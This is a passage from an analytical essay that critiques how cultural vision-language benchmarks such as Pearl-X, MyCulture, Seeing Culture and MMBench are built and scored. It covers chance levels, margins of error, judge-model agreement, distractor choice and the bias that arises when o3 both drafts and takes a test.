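A missing category may explain part of the gap. The printed list has no column for festivals, but the workflow diagram includes "Henna Night", a celebration before a wedding, as an example of a concept. If the full list has three celebrations that the printed one lacks, it has 61 entries including the four repeats, or 57 different concepts. UBC-NLP's *PEARL-X Dataset*, the download page for the questions, also gives the number as 61. Anyone who accepts the page's access conditions could check by counting the concepts in the data.

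The kinds of concepts on the list affect the test more than their exact number. Animals, plants and landscapes make up 15 of the 54 entries, including the fennec fox, the olive tree and the Red Sea coast. A fennec fox looks much the same in Algeria and Tunisia, so a question about national differences has to be about something other than its appearance, such as what it symbolises. Garments and dishes suit Pearl-X's purpose better because people in each country make them differently.

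The team found 347 pictures on the open web, which they describe as about three per concept. The average across the 61 concepts is 5.7, so three may be the figure for each country's version of a concept. For privacy, they masked people's faces or replaced them with synthetic ones. In pictures of headgear, this means editing the area right beside the object.

### How o3 drafted the questions

For each concept, the team gave o3 the pictures, the concept's name and a set of question templates. They asked it for two or three questions about a single picture and two or three about several pictures, each with answer options and the correct answer. They told o3, "Be creative and don't stick to these templates." People then reviewed all the questions for accuracy, meaning, errors and variety. The finished set has 367 questions, 177 with one picture and 190 with several.

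The file name of each picture included its country, so o3 could label one agal Qatari and another Saudi without looking at the cords. If two cords looked identical, o3 could still write a question asking which was which, and its answer key would match the file names. A person who saw only the pictures would have to guess. Reviewers who also knew the countries might miss the problem because the key would look right to them. A simple check would be to have people from the region answer the questions without seeing the labels, as Park and colleagues did with a sample of their Korean questions.

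Alwajih and colleagues don't report how many drafts the reviewers rejected, and the number is hard to infer from the totals. If the team had run the request once per concept and o3 had kept to its limits, it would have written at most six questions for each of the 61 concepts. That makes 366, one fewer than the finished set, even if the reviewers had rejected none. Probably either o3 wrote more questions than the team asked for, or the team ran some requests again.

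The reviewers' backgrounds matter because the differences between countries are small. Pearl's annotators came from nine countries, and annotators from neighbouring countries covered the rest. Saudi Arabia was the only one of the six Gulf monarchies represented. If the same people reviewed Pearl-X, Saudis or other neighbours decided what is typical of a Qatari or Kuwaiti agal. They probably know more about this than most people elsewhere, but a Qatari might disagree with them.

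### Answers in the picture and answers from memory

Some templates produce questions whose answers are visible in the picture. With others, the model can at best identify the country from the picture and has to recall the rest. The table sorts seven of the multi-image templates, using Alwajih and colleagues' examples.

| Task | What the pictures supply | What the model must recall |
|---|---|---|
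| Say whether all the pictures show the agal worn in the same way | The whole answer | What an agal is |
| Pick the picture that shows the first step in cooking kabsa | The stage of cooking | A little about cooking |
| Pick the picture that is not kabsa | The look of each dish | What kabsa looks like |
| Match each agal to Qatar, Saudi Arabia or Iraq | The shape and decoration of each cord | Which style belongs to which country |
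| Pick the oldest form of the agal | The cord, and perhaps the age of the photograph | How the style has changed |
| Sort pictures of kabsa by whether the dish contains cardamom | Very little | Each country's recipe |
| Order Saudi, Omani and Yemeni kabsa by spiciness | At best, which dish is which | Which country's version is hotter |

Matching headbands to countries comes closest to the stated purpose of Pearl-X, because the difference is visible and a model needs cultural knowledge to interpret it. Finding the picture that isn't kabsa can be easy or hard, depending on the odd one out. Almost any model could reject a bowl of soup, but mandi, another Arab dish of rice and meat, can look very similar to kabsa. A model can tell whether several men wear the agal in the same way by comparing the pictures, with hardly any knowledge of Arab culture.

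The spiciness template has a more serious problem. A photograph doesn't show how hot a dish is, and the cook who made this plate of Yemeni kabsa may have used no chilli. The answer key can only come from a generalisation such as "Yemeni food is hotter than Omani food". To get the mark, a model must give the answer that fits this stereotype, and a model that correctly replies that the pictures don't show spiciness gets nothing. The generalisation may well be true of most Yemeni and Omani cooking, and knowing it is a kind of cultural knowledge, but asking about it in plain words would test it more fairly.

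The cardamom template has much the same weakness. Whole pods are sometimes visible on top of the rice, but ground cardamom is not, and families within a country use different recipes.

### Questions that name both the item and the country

The single-image templates use phrases such as "in this country" and "here". A model would have to work out the country from the picture before it could answer. In the examples, however, Alwajih and colleagues replaced these phrases with the names of countries:

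- What is another name for kabsa in Yemen? (mandi, saltah, saloona or zurbian)
- What is the main ingredient that distinguishes Omani kabsa? (fenugreek, cardamom, dried lime or turmeric)
- Which historical period is associated with the appearance of machbus, a Gulf name for kabsa, in Kuwait? (Abbasid, Ottoman, Andalusian or Fatimid)

These questions can all be answered without a picture. All ten single-image examples name both the item and the country, and only one clearly asks about something visible, the decoration that marks an agal as Qatari. Pearl, by contrast, has a rule against naming the object. The examples may not be in the finished benchmark, and reviewers may have removed questions like them. Testing models on the text alone would show how many remain, but Alwajih and colleagues report no such test for Pearl-X.

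Some of the examples would be doubtful even as text questions. Perhaps none of the four options in the kabsa question is another name for the dish, because mandi and zurbian are separate Yemeni dishes of rice and meat, and the concept list has its own entry for mandi. Someone could answer the machbus question correctly without knowing anything about the dish. Anyone who knows that the town of Kuwait is only a few centuries old would lean towards the Ottomans, because the other three periods ended before the town was founded.

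### The scores and their margin of error

Alwajih and colleagues tested 11 models on Pearl-X. The table lists nine of them, with the number of correct answers calculated from the percentages. The last column shows the same models' scores on the 591 closed questions in Pearl-Lite, a sample of Pearl that the team made to make commercial models cheaper to test.

| Model | Pearl-X | Correct out of 367 | Pearl-Lite, closed questions |
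|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 78.75% | 289 | 86.97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.93% | 286 | 89.00% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73.57% | 270 | 79.36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 71.66% | 263 | 80.03% |
| Aya Vision 32B | 71.66% | 263 | 75.63% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.21% | 254 | 80.88% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.21% | 254 | 76.82% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.31% | 225 | 73.77% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 59.67% | 219 | 73.10% |

The top two models differ by three questions. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

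1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 0.7875 and *n* = 367, the margin is about 4.2 percentage points, so o3's score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 75% to 83%. The real margin is probably wider, because the formula treats the questions as independent. Pearl-X has about six questions per concept, often with the same pictures, so a model that doesn't recognise a dish may get several questions about it wrong.

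Comparing two models question by question can be more precise than comparing their totals, because both answered the same questions, but even this couldn't establish o3's lead. In the case most favourable to o3, it correctly answered three questions that Gemini missed, and the two models got the same result on every other question. If the models were equally good, each of those three questions would be equally likely to favour either model, and all three would favour the same model one time in four. If the models differed on more questions, the evidence for o3 would be even weaker.

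The gap between o3 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B is 19 questions. Treated as two separate samples, these scores are also too close to separate at the 95% level. Comparing the models question by question might separate them if they differed on fewer than about 94 of the 367 questions. The team promised to release the models' full answers, which would make this comparison possible. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

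Alwajih and colleagues conclude that models trained for reasoning generally do better on Pearl-X, and that explicit reasoning matters for small cultural differences. The open models' scores give little support for this. The team classes Qwen2.5-VL-32B as a reasoning model, and it beat the 72B model on Pearl's open questions. But on Pearl-X, the four Qwen models rank in order of size, and the 32B model ties with Aya Vision 32B, which the team doesn't describe as a reasoning model. o3 and Gemini lead the table, but they differ from the open models in much more than reasoning, including their training data.

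A score for each type of question would be more useful than the total. The team gives results by country and by type of open question for Pearl-Lite, but only one overall percentage per model for Pearl-X. They don't separate single-image questions from multi-image ones or true/false questions from multiple-choice ones, so readers can tell only that random guessing would score somewhere between 25% and 50%. Suppose half the questions can be answered from the images alone and half depend on recall. A model could get 95% of the first half and 62% of the second, for a total of 78.5%. Another could do the reverse and get the same total. The first model would need to learn more about Arab countries, and the second would need to interpret images more accurately.

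### Testing a model on questions it wrote

o3 helped to choose the concepts, drafted the questions, their wrong options and their keys, and then came first on the test. GPT-4-Turbo had a similar double role in Park and colleagues' Korean benchmark.

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied tests written by language models, mainly for translation, and found that the tests systematically favoured the models that wrote them. Each model ranked itself first, contrary to the ranking the other models agreed on. Part of the bias came from the test material, because each model wrote texts in its own style even when the researchers asked for variety. Part came from the marking, and the bias grew when the same model did both. *Silencer* (2025) also found self-bias in mathematical reasoning and language understanding, and treats the model that writes the questions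 separately from the one that supplies the answers. In Pearl-X, o3 wrote the questions and supplied the answers, subject to human review, so the benchmark may favour it.

The bias in translation may be larger than the bias in Pearl-X, where the pictures are real, the questions are short and people have reviewed the wording. But a model that writes questions can also gain an advantage if the questions cover facts it can recall. Suppose there are 100 facts about Arab headgear, and o3 can recall 70 of them and writes one question about each. Reviewers check all 70 questions and find them correct. o3 then scores 100%. Another model that can recall 70 of the 100 facts, independently of which ones o3 can recall, would answer 49 of the 70 questions on average, or 70%. o3 scores 30 points higher even though both models can recall the same number of facts and each question is fair.

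Human review can correct a wrong answer key, clarify an ambiguous question and replace a silly distractor. It can't easily add questions that o3 didn't generate, because reviewers work from o3's drafts. The distractors also still mostly reflect what o3 treats as plausible. If o3 doesn't associate a certain decoration with Oman, it won't use Oman as a distractor in a question about that decoration. People would have to write new questions from their own knowledge to fix this.

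o3 still got 78 of the 367 questions wrong, so its advantage was far from complete. It had seen the countries' names when it wrote the questions, and as a test-taker it may have had to recognise them from the pictures. Reviewers may also have changed some keys that o3 had got wrong. Those 78 questions would be worth studying, since they could show how much of the test depends on information that was only in the file names.

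The published scores allow a rough check of whether a model does better on questions it drafted. Qwen drafted Pearl-Lite and o3 drafted Pearl-X. Gemini beat o3 by 2.0 points on the closed questions of Pearl-Lite, but o3 beat Gemini by 0.8 on Pearl-X. Self-bias would produce a shift in this direction, but the shift of 2.9 points has a margin of error of about 7 points. The two tests also differ in content, and the team used an earlier preview of Gemini for Pearl-X.

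Qwen2.5-VL-72B's scores, however, are weak evidence that drafting the questions didn't help it much. On Pearl's full set of closed questions, which it had drafted, it scored 79.55%, slightly behind Gemma 3 27B at 79.86%. On Pearl-X, which it hadn't drafted, it was more than four points ahead of Gemma. If drafting had helped Qwen much, it should have done better against Gemma on Pearl than on Pearl-X. These results don't rule out a bias of a few points, which would be enough to change the order at the top of Pearl-X.

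A better check would be to have several models draft questions from the same pictures and test every model on every set. If o3 did better on the set it drafted than its results on the other sets would predict, the difference would estimate its advantage. The simplest precaution is to draft the questions with a model that won't be ranked.

### Marking the open answers in Pearl

For Pearl's open questions, Alwajih and colleagues use a VLM as a judge. It scores each answer's correctness, coherence, detail and fluency from 1 to 5, with a reference answer for comparison. The overall score is a weighted average:

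0.4 × correctness + 0.2 × coherence + 0.2 × detail + 0.2 × fluency

More than half of the weight goes to qualities other than correctness. A completely wrong answer that scored 1 for correctness and 5 for everything else would get 3.4 overall, close to the 3.46 that Qwen2.5-VL-72B averaged on Pearl. That is an extreme case, but the averages also show the effect: the smallest Qwen model got 2.48 for correctness and 3.60 for fluency, which raised its overall score to 2.74.

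The judge also gives a Cultural Awareness Score, which is 1 if the answer mentions the culturally specific elements that the reference answer requires and 0 if it doesn't. This is the Pearl measure closest to the benchmark's stated subject, and also the one on which human and model scores differed most when the team compared them on a sample of 70 open questions. In the preprint, Alwajih and colleagues report that human raters found the required elements in 21.15% of one model's answers, while the figures from two judge models were 63.00% and 60.87%. The overall scores from people and models were closer.

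A few borderline answers can't explain a threefold difference. The raters and the judges may have applied different rules. If the reference names a dish, its region and the occasion for it, a strict rater might require all three, while a lenient judge might accept any one. The judges may also have given credit for general remarks about "Arab hospitality" that any model could produce. The human figure isn't a firm standard either, because rater agreement in the preprint was modest: 0.379 on one measure (α) and 0.516 on another (κ), where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

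For the final paper, Alwajih and colleagues used a different judge, InternVL3.5-38B, which isn't one of the models they tested. Four native speakers again scored 70 open answers, and the team measured agreement on the overall score with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree completely. It was 0.537 for a single human rater and 0.823 for the average of all four, which is higher because averaging cancels out some individual differences. The correlation between the new judge and the human average was 0.708 (95% interval 0.57 to 0.81), which the team considers good agreement.

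This type of correlation measures whether raters put the answers in a similar order with similar gaps, and it ignores a constant difference in strictness. If the judge gave every answer one point more than the humans did, the correlation would still be perfect. A result of 0.708 therefore supports using the judge to compare answers, but it doesn't show that a 4 from the judge means the same as a 4 from a person.

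On Pearl-Lite, the final paper reports Cultural Awareness Scores of 87.09% for o3, 83.11% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 66.56% for the best open model. These are among its most striking results, but it has no new human check of the metric. If the new judge overscores answers as much as the earlier ones did, people might find the required cultural details in far fewer of these answers. The ranking could still be right if the judge overscores every model equally. But a judge that gives credit for any cultural-sounding detail would favour models that write long answers, and o3 also has the highest score for detail.

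## Question types, chance levels and scoring

Pearl-X's templates require a model to match, sort, order and pick out pictures, and a program can mark all these answers right or wrong. But the score expected from guessing varies widely by question type. A score of 50% is no better than guessing on true/false questions, but it is about twelve times the chance level on questions that involve putting four pictures in order.

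### Four pictures, five questions

Suppose a benchmark has four photographs of men wearing the agal, one each from Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan, taken in four different decades. A question writer could use them in at least five ways.

| Question | Possible answers | Chance level | A shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false: all four men are wearing an agal | 2 | 1/2 (50%) | Always answer "true", if most statements in the test are true |
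| Odd one out: which cord comes from a country with no Gulf coast? | 4 | 1/4 (25%) | Pick the photograph with the most unusual background |
| Sorting: which cords come from Gulf monarchies, and which from elsewhere? | 16 | 1/16 (6.25%) | Separate glass towers from old streets |
| Matching: which cord belongs to which country? | 24 | 1/24 (4.2%) | Recognise three skylines and work out the fourth country by elimination |
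| Ordering: put the photographs in order from oldest to newest | 24 | 1/24 (4.2%) | Put black-and-white photographs first |

In the matching question, the first picture can go with any of four countries, the second with any of the remaining three, and so on, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible answers. The same calculation applies to ordering. In the sorting question, each picture can go into either of two groups, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible answers. If the instructions rule out an empty group, 14 answers remain and the chance level rises from 1/16 to 1/14. If they also specify two pictures per group, only six answers remain and the chance level is 1/6.

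The chance level also depends on whether the benchmark marks each pair separately or gives credit only when all four are correct. In the matching question, a random guesser has a 1/4 chance of giving each picture the right country, so it scores 25% on average when pairs are marked separately. Only one of the 24 possible answers has all four pairs correct, so the average falls to 4.2% when credit requires all four.

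None of the 24 possible answers has exactly three correct pairs, because three correct matches leave only the correct country for the fourth. This makes matching easier than it looks. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of recognising each cord and guesses among the remaining countries when it doesn't. It recognises all four cords only 6% of the time, but it matches all four correctly 54% of the time. Adding two countries that don't belong to any picture would reduce the 54% to 18%, since a model that recognised three cords would still have three countries to choose from for the fourth.

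### When the options are ready-made

All these calculations assume that the model builds its own answer. If a benchmark offers four complete answers to choose from, the chance level for sorting, matching and ordering questions becomes 1/4. Ready-made options can also let a model find the right answer from a single fact.

*MyCulture* (Hew, Low and colleagues, 2025), a text-only benchmark of Malaysian culture written in Malay, compares 1,326 questions that have ready-made options with 1,326 that have the same content but no ready-made combinations. One example asks for the home states of four kinds of traditional dress. In the version with options, all four options give the same state for the first garment, so that match tests nothing. Only the correct option pairs Iban dress with Sarawak, so a model that knows where the Iban live can get full marks without knowing anything about the other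 three garments.

The printed example without options lists the garments and the states in matching order, so the correct answer pairs the first with the first and so on down the lists. An example about Chinese New Year likewise lists the activities in the order the answer requires. If the test questions follow the same pattern, a model could get them right by copying out the letters in order. Shuffling the lists would prevent this.

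Hew and colleagues put the chance level for matching four items at 0.17%, or 1 in 576. They seem to have counted 16 choices for the first pair, nine for the second, four for the third and one for the last. This counts each set of matches 24 times, once for every order in which the four pairs could be listed. There are only 24 different answers, so the chance level is 4.2%. Their figure for ordering, 1 in 64, is also too low if the model knows it has to use all four items, because it includes incomplete answers. Ordering also has 24 complete answers, so it is as hard to guess as matching, although their analysis treats matching as much harder.

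All 14 models they tested did worse without ready-made options, by between 17 and 43 percentage points. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 67.9% to 38.4%. To see how much of this comes from guessing, one can use a chance-corrected score:

(*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Here *s* is the raw score and *c* is the chance level. The result is 0 for a model that does no better than guessing and 1 for a perfect score. If every question in the first form has four options, GPT-4o's corrected score is 57%. Without options, the chance level is between 1/24 and 1/15, depending on the type of question, and the corrected score is about 35%. The correction reduces the drop from 29 points to about 22, so guessing explains roughly a quarter of the original drop. Eliminating wrong options may explain some of the rest.

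Some of the fall also comes from how models format their answers, not from what they know about Malaysia. MaLLaM Small, a Malaysian model, dropped from 61.5% to 19.5% when the options were removed, but it scored 38.3% without options when it had to reply in a fixed format. Nearly half of its drop therefore came from the way it wrote its answers. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 37.2% to 2.9% when the fixed format was required, because it didn't follow it. A score below the chance level is often a sign that the marking program couldn't use the answers.

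### Putting artefacts in order

Ranjan, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, built a set of 600 questions about Indian artefacts from prehistory to modern times, with 100 questions for each of six tasks. They use "cultural anachronism" to mean interpreting an object with ideas, materials or techniques from the wrong period. The best model they tested was GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025 and has since replaced with stronger models. The last column of the table corrects GPT-5.2's scores for chance.

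| Task | Score | Chance level | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select the materials that didn't exist at the time | 92.1% | 6.25% | 91.6% |
| Date one artefact, with four periods to choose from | 65.0% | 25% | 53.3% |
| Find the one artefact in four from another period | 57.1% | 25% | 42.8% |
| Select the techniques that existed at the time | 56.0% | 6.25% | 53.1% |
| Find the three artefacts in five from the same period | 45.2% | 10% | 39.1% |
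| Put four artefacts in order | 37.2% | 4.2% | 34.5% |

Scores for dating an artefact are nine points higher than for selecting techniques, but the two are level after correcting for chance. The correction also shrinks the gap between picking one artefact from four and picking three from five, from 12 points to less than four. Ordering is the hardest task with or without the correction. Its score has a margin of error of more than nine points because it has only 100 questions. Ranjan and colleagues report much smaller margins, which measure how much the score varied over five runs of the same questions and don't include variation from the choice of artefacts.

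The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly, but most models do something in between. In the question about materials, for example, the wrong materials include obviously modern ones such as plastic, so a model that sees only that a pot is old can select plastic without knowing whether the pot is from the Bronze Age or the Middle Ages. The high score on this question may show little more than an ability to recognize that an object is old.

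Models can also answer wrongly because they rely on how objects look. Ranjan and colleagues found that models tended to treat worn objects as older. GPT-5.2 placed a well-preserved Bronze Age seal after a weathered sculpture from the Classical period, which began about 2,000 years after the Bronze Age ended. Models also grouped objects made of the same material, such as terracotta, regardless of age. These habits would give the right answer when the oldest object was also the most worn, or when the objects from one period were all terracotta.

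### Credit for nearly right answers

All-or-nothing marking gives the same zero to a model that swaps two neighbouring artefacts and to one that reverses the whole sequence. A common alternative is Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of pictures and asks whether the model put the older one first. Four pictures make six pairs, so

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / 6

A perfect order scores 1, a complete reversal scores −1, and random orders average 0. Swapping two neighbours leaves five pairs right and one wrong, which gives τ = 4/6, or about 0.67.

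When Ranjan and colleagues re-marked one run using τ, GPT-4o had 30.4% of its sequences completely right but an average τ of 0.62, so it put about 81% of the pairs in the right order. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, had 14.0% of its sequences completely right and an average τ of 0.407, or about 70% of pairs. They keep all-or-nothing marking as their main measure because a museum that displays objects in a partly correct order still misrepresents history. That makes sense for deciding whether to use a model in a museum, but τ is more useful for finding out what a model knows, and it shows that both models knew a good deal about the order.

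Partial credit can also make a model look better than it is, unless the benchmark reports the average score from guessing. For the task of picking the three correct artefacts out of five, Ranjan and colleagues used Jaccard similarity, the number of artefacts that appear in both the model's answer and the key, divided by the number that appear in either. Any choice of three must include at least one correct artefact. Of the ten possible choices, three score 0.2, six score 0.5 and one scores 1, so guessing averages 0.46. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 0.495, barely above guessing, and GPT-4o's 0.564 was also much closer to guessing than to a perfect score.

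### Choosing the wrong options

*Seeing Culture* (Satar, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the choice of distractors matters, using 1,065 pictures from seven Southeast Asian countries. Each question describes an object without naming it, and the model chooses from four pictures in the same category, such as weddings or musical instruments. In one version the distractors come from the same country as the right picture, in another they come from other countries, and in a third they come from both.

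OpenAI's o3 chose correctly 91.1% of the time when the distractors came from other countries and 73.7% when they came from the same country. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 61.5% to 44.2%. The gaps were about the same size when the researchers compared equal samples of 664 questions. They attribute the gaps to clues about the country, which the questions often contain. One question asks about an object that symbolises blessings from elders in "a traditional Thai wedding". A model can answer it without knowing the object if only one of the pictures looks Thai, but not if all four show Thai weddings.

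Distractors taken at random from the whole collection are easy to rule out. If the question is about a Thai headband and the other pictures show a drum, a boat and a bowl of noodles, the model can choose correctly from the word "headband" alone. Distractors from the same country remove country as a clue, but the objects may still look very different. Distractors that show a similar object from a neighbouring country test whether the model can detect the details that distinguish the two.

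Abootorabi, Ghahroodi and colleagues (2026) tried to generate such distractors automatically for *Almieyar-Oryx-BloomBench*, a set of 7,747 questions in English and Arabic, only some of them about culture. They instructed a language model to make one of the three wrong options a tempting "trap", and suggested mixing up similar regional features, such as Qatari and Emirati dress. Emirati men's robes usually have no collar and a long tassel at the neck, while Qatari ones usually have a shirt collar, so this is a good test if the picture shows the neck clearly. If the picture shows the man from behind, the trap may be as good an answer as the one marked correct.

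Traps can also create questions with two right answers when neighbouring countries share an object. To avoid this, Satar and colleagues kept a list of pictures that must not appear together, which reduced the same-country and other-country versions from more than 1,000 questions each to just over 800.

Models instructed to write plausible distractors don't always do so. In one of BloomBench's published examples, the image shows a classical statue and the question is which element creates a "stylistic anachronism". The options are the statue's curly hair, its facial expression, its drapery and a modern smartphone, so the question can be answered without the image.

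### Marking the object

A model can choose the right picture because of the background or the people in it. To check whether the model has found the object itself, Satar and colleagues have it mark the object in the picture after a correct choice. They score the marked region by intersection over union (IoU), the area it shares with the correct region divided by the total area the two cover. For example, a box of the right size that is shifted sideways by half its width has an IoU of 1/3, because the overlap is half a box and the total is one and a half boxes.

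With distractors from the same country, o3's average IoU was only 0.31 on the questions where it chose the right picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.17, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's was 0.45, although Qwen chose the right picture much less often. Satar and colleagues conclude that models often can't point to the evidence for their answers.

However, some models may be bad at drawing boxes. The researchers checked this by naming the object and asking the models to mark it. The averages rose to 0.47 for o3, 0.31 for Gemini and 0.62 for Qwen. The rise of about 0.16 is a rough estimate of how much the models lost by having to work out which object the question meant. The remaining shortfall may come from not knowing what the named object looks like or from poor box-drawing. Asking the models to mark ordinary objects, such as chairs, in the same pictures would help separate these two causes.

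Models' scores are also hard to compare, because each model marks objects only in the pictures it chose correctly. A stronger model reaches this step on more of the difficult questions, which could lower its average.

In GlobalRG, an earlier benchmark, the question always names the object. Bhatia, Ravi and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *From Local Concepts to Universals*. They collected 591 pictures from 15 countries and asked models to draw a box around an object such as a *molinillo*, a Mexican whisk. A box counts as correct if its IoU with the object's own box is above 0.5. The object's own box fills less than 30% of each picture, so a model can't succeed by boxing the whole image. Every picture contains at least three objects, so a model that didn't know the word could still be right up to a third of the time if it picked one at random and drew the box well.

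The best model, Grounding DINO, an object-detection model, averaged 48%. Mistakes in this test are easier to interpret than a wrong letter on a multiple-choice question. Asked to find the *bayong*, a Philippine bag, models often drew a box around a person, which suggests that they hadn't learned the word. For the *ogene*, a Nigerian double bell, some boxed a person's arm, perhaps because an arm has a similar shape. These results are from 2024, and several of the models are older.

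### Position bias and circular evaluation

Some models favour a particular letter or position when they guess. If the correct answer is "A" in 40% of a benchmark's questions, a model that always answers "A" scores 40%. Satar and colleagues put 24% to 26% of the correct answers in each position, so such a model would score about 25%. It would still get credit for the questions it guesses correctly.

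*MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023), a general benchmark for VLMs, introduced a stricter method called circular evaluation. A program asks each question as many times as it has options, shifting the options by one place each time, and counts the question as correct only if the model is right every time. In the paper's example, a picture shows four apples and the options are 4, 3, 2 and 1. The correct letter is A in the first round, then D, C and B as the options shift. The model answers A, D, B and B, so it gets no credit even though it is right three times out of four.

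A model that always answers "A" now scores 0. A model that picks a letter at random each time has a (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256, chance of passing a four-option question, so the chance level falls from 25% to 0.4%. The disadvantage is that testing takes four times as many runs.

Circular evaluation doesn't detect guesses based on what the options mean. Suppose a model recognises a robe as coming from the Gulf, can't tell Qatari from Emirati dress, and always chooses the Emirates because it has seen more pictures of Dubai. If the Emirates is the correct answer, the model passes all four rotations and the benchmark counts its guess as knowledge. To detect these guesses, a cultural benchmark would also need enough questions on which Qatar is the correct answer and the Emirates is a distractor.

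The same idea applies to pictures. A program can change the order of the images in an odd-one-out question and shuffle the list of countries in a matching question. Shuffling the countries would also expose a model that pairs the two lists in order.

### Reading the answer

A scoring program that accepts only option letters is unfair to some models, because they lose far more marks than others. When Liu, Duan and colleagues used GPT-4 to match replies in other forms to the options, VisualGLM-6B gained 23 points and Qwen-VL-Plus gained 15, while Gemini Pro Vision gained less than one.

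In one test, Abootorabi and colleagues scored models without using answer letters. They averaged the probability a model assigned to the tokens in each option and took the option with the highest average as the model's answer. On the English questions, Gemma 3 27B scored 88.3% when it answered by letter but only 33.6% by this method. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell less, from 86.9% to 65.4%, and so ranked above Gemma.

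The researchers take the drop as a sign that Gemma relies on surface patterns. But their formula includes only the picture and the question, so the model's input may not have included the other options. In that case the model can't compare them, and an option may score badly because the model would have worded the same answer differently. On questions that test recognition and recall, Gemma 3 27B got 14% right, well below the 25% expected from guessing, though it answered 86% of the same questions correctly by letter. Lack of knowledge alone would lower its accuracy only to about 25%, so something about the wording of the wrong options must have raised their scores. The method is therefore a poor measure of the model's knowledge.

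### Several pictures at once

A model may recognise each of four cords and still fail to match them because it mixes up the pictures or loses track of their labels. A cultural benchmark would count this failure as missing cultural knowledge.

*M5* (Schneider and Sitaram, 2024) includes an outlier task that shows the model five photographs and a statement that is true of all but one. The model has to find the exception, so the chance level is 20%. In another task, the model judges whether a statement about two photographs from the same collection of household scenes is true or false. On the English questions, the open model MiniCPM-V scored 80% on the true/false task and 20% on the outlier task, Qwen-VL scored 82% and 16%, and Google's Gemini Pro Vision scored 79% and 52%.

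Cultural understanding is unlikely to explain the difference between MiniCPM-V's results on the pairs and on the sets of five. Many open models at that time had been trained mainly on single images, which probably explains much of it. The statements also often require little cultural knowledge. In a Swahili example about soap, the odd one out is the only image with a person in it. A low score on the task, which later work such as *Centurio* (2025) has reused, shouldn't by itself count as evidence that a model lacks cultural knowledge.

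Ranjan and colleagues may have made the opposite mistake. They argue that the main difficulty in their benchmark is comparing artefacts rather than knowing about them. As evidence, they examined 96 of GPT-4o's wrong answers and classed 63% as failures of comparison, including all 16 from the ordering task. In such a failure, the model recognises each artefact but puts them in the wrong order.

This is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's results on single artefacts, where it chose the right period only 60.3% of the time. At that rate, it would date all four artefacts in a question correctly about 13% of the time, so many of the 16 wrong orders would probably include a wrong date. The researchers may have accepted roughly correct dates, or they may have been inclined to blame errors in a comparison task on the comparison itself.

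GPT-5.2's low score on ordering doesn't imply a special weakness in comparison either, because gaps in its knowledge of dates could account for it. Its corrected score for dating was 53%. A model that knew the dates of 53% of artefacts and placed the others at random would get the whole order right about 19% of the time, while GPT-5.2 did so 37.2% of the time. It probably did better because its wrong dates were often close. The artefacts in each ordering question come from periods at least two steps apart, so a date wrong by one period doesn't usually spoil the order.

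Separating the two explanations would take a few extra questions for each set of pictures:

1. Show each picture alone and ask for its country or period.
2. Give the correct countries or periods in words, without pictures, and ask for the same matching or ordering.
3. Show four pictures that need no cultural knowledge, such as a candle at four stages of burning, and ask the model to put them in order.

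A model that fails the first test lacks the knowledge or can't recognise the object. If it passes the first two but fails both the candles and the original question, it has trouble handling several pictures at once. Researchers could then score the original questions using only the sets in which the model identified every picture correctly. Ranjan and colleagues' single-artefact task is a partial version of this check, but they sampled its pictures separately, so we can't tell from it whether GPT-5.2 knew the dates of the artefacts it put in the wrong order.

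## Coverage of regions and score gaps between them

A benchmark's total score also depends on how its questions are spread across countries. If most questions are about countries on which models do well, a model can score highly overall and still fail on questions about other countries.

### Where Pearl's pictures come from

In their preprint, Alwajih and colleagues give the number of pictures in the Pearl collection for each country and domain. The table below shows eight of the 19 countries and six of the ten domains.

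| Country | Geography | Architecture | Landmarks | Food | Clothing | Festivals | All ten domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 1,546 | 400 | 982 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 3,165 |
| Palestine | 76 | 1,091 | 294 | 393 | 93 | 0 | 2,287 |
| Morocco | 310 | 223 | 123 | 235 | 105 | 1 | 1,641 |
| Egypt | 211 | 463 | 264 | 162 | 1 | 1 | 1,372 |
| Saudi Arabia | 356 | 220 | 0 | 33 | 12 | 14 | 889 |
| Qatar | 144 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 162 |
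| United Arab Emirates | 135 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 149 |
| Tunisia | 0 | 92 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 116 |
| All 19 countries | 5,455 | 4,304 | 1,963 | 1,205 | 326 | 16 | 16,085 |

A fifth of the pictures come from Jordan, 27 times as many as from Tunisia. More than half come from Jordan, Palestine, Morocco and Egypt together. The numbers probably reflect how much Wikipedia's volunteers have written about and photographed each country. Population doesn't explain them, since Egypt has roughly ten times as many people as Jordan but fewer than half as many pictures.

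Geography and architecture make up 61% of the collection, and clothing 2%. The collection has 16 festival pictures, 14 of them from Saudi Arabia. Nine countries, including Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, have no clothing pictures, so the main collection can hardly test knowledge of Gulf dress such as the agal. Morocco is the only country with pictures in every domain, and 71 of the 190 combinations of country and domain have no pictures.

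Some of the empty combinations of country and category may reflect how the team sorted the pictures. Syria has 877 architecture pictures and no landmark pictures, although a ruin such as Palmyra could go under either heading. The total is also uncertain, because the table adds up to 16,085 pictures but the text of the same preprint gives 12,637. Perhaps the table counts a picture more than once if it illustrates several articles. All of these are counts of pictures in the collection, and the balance of the test questions may differ.

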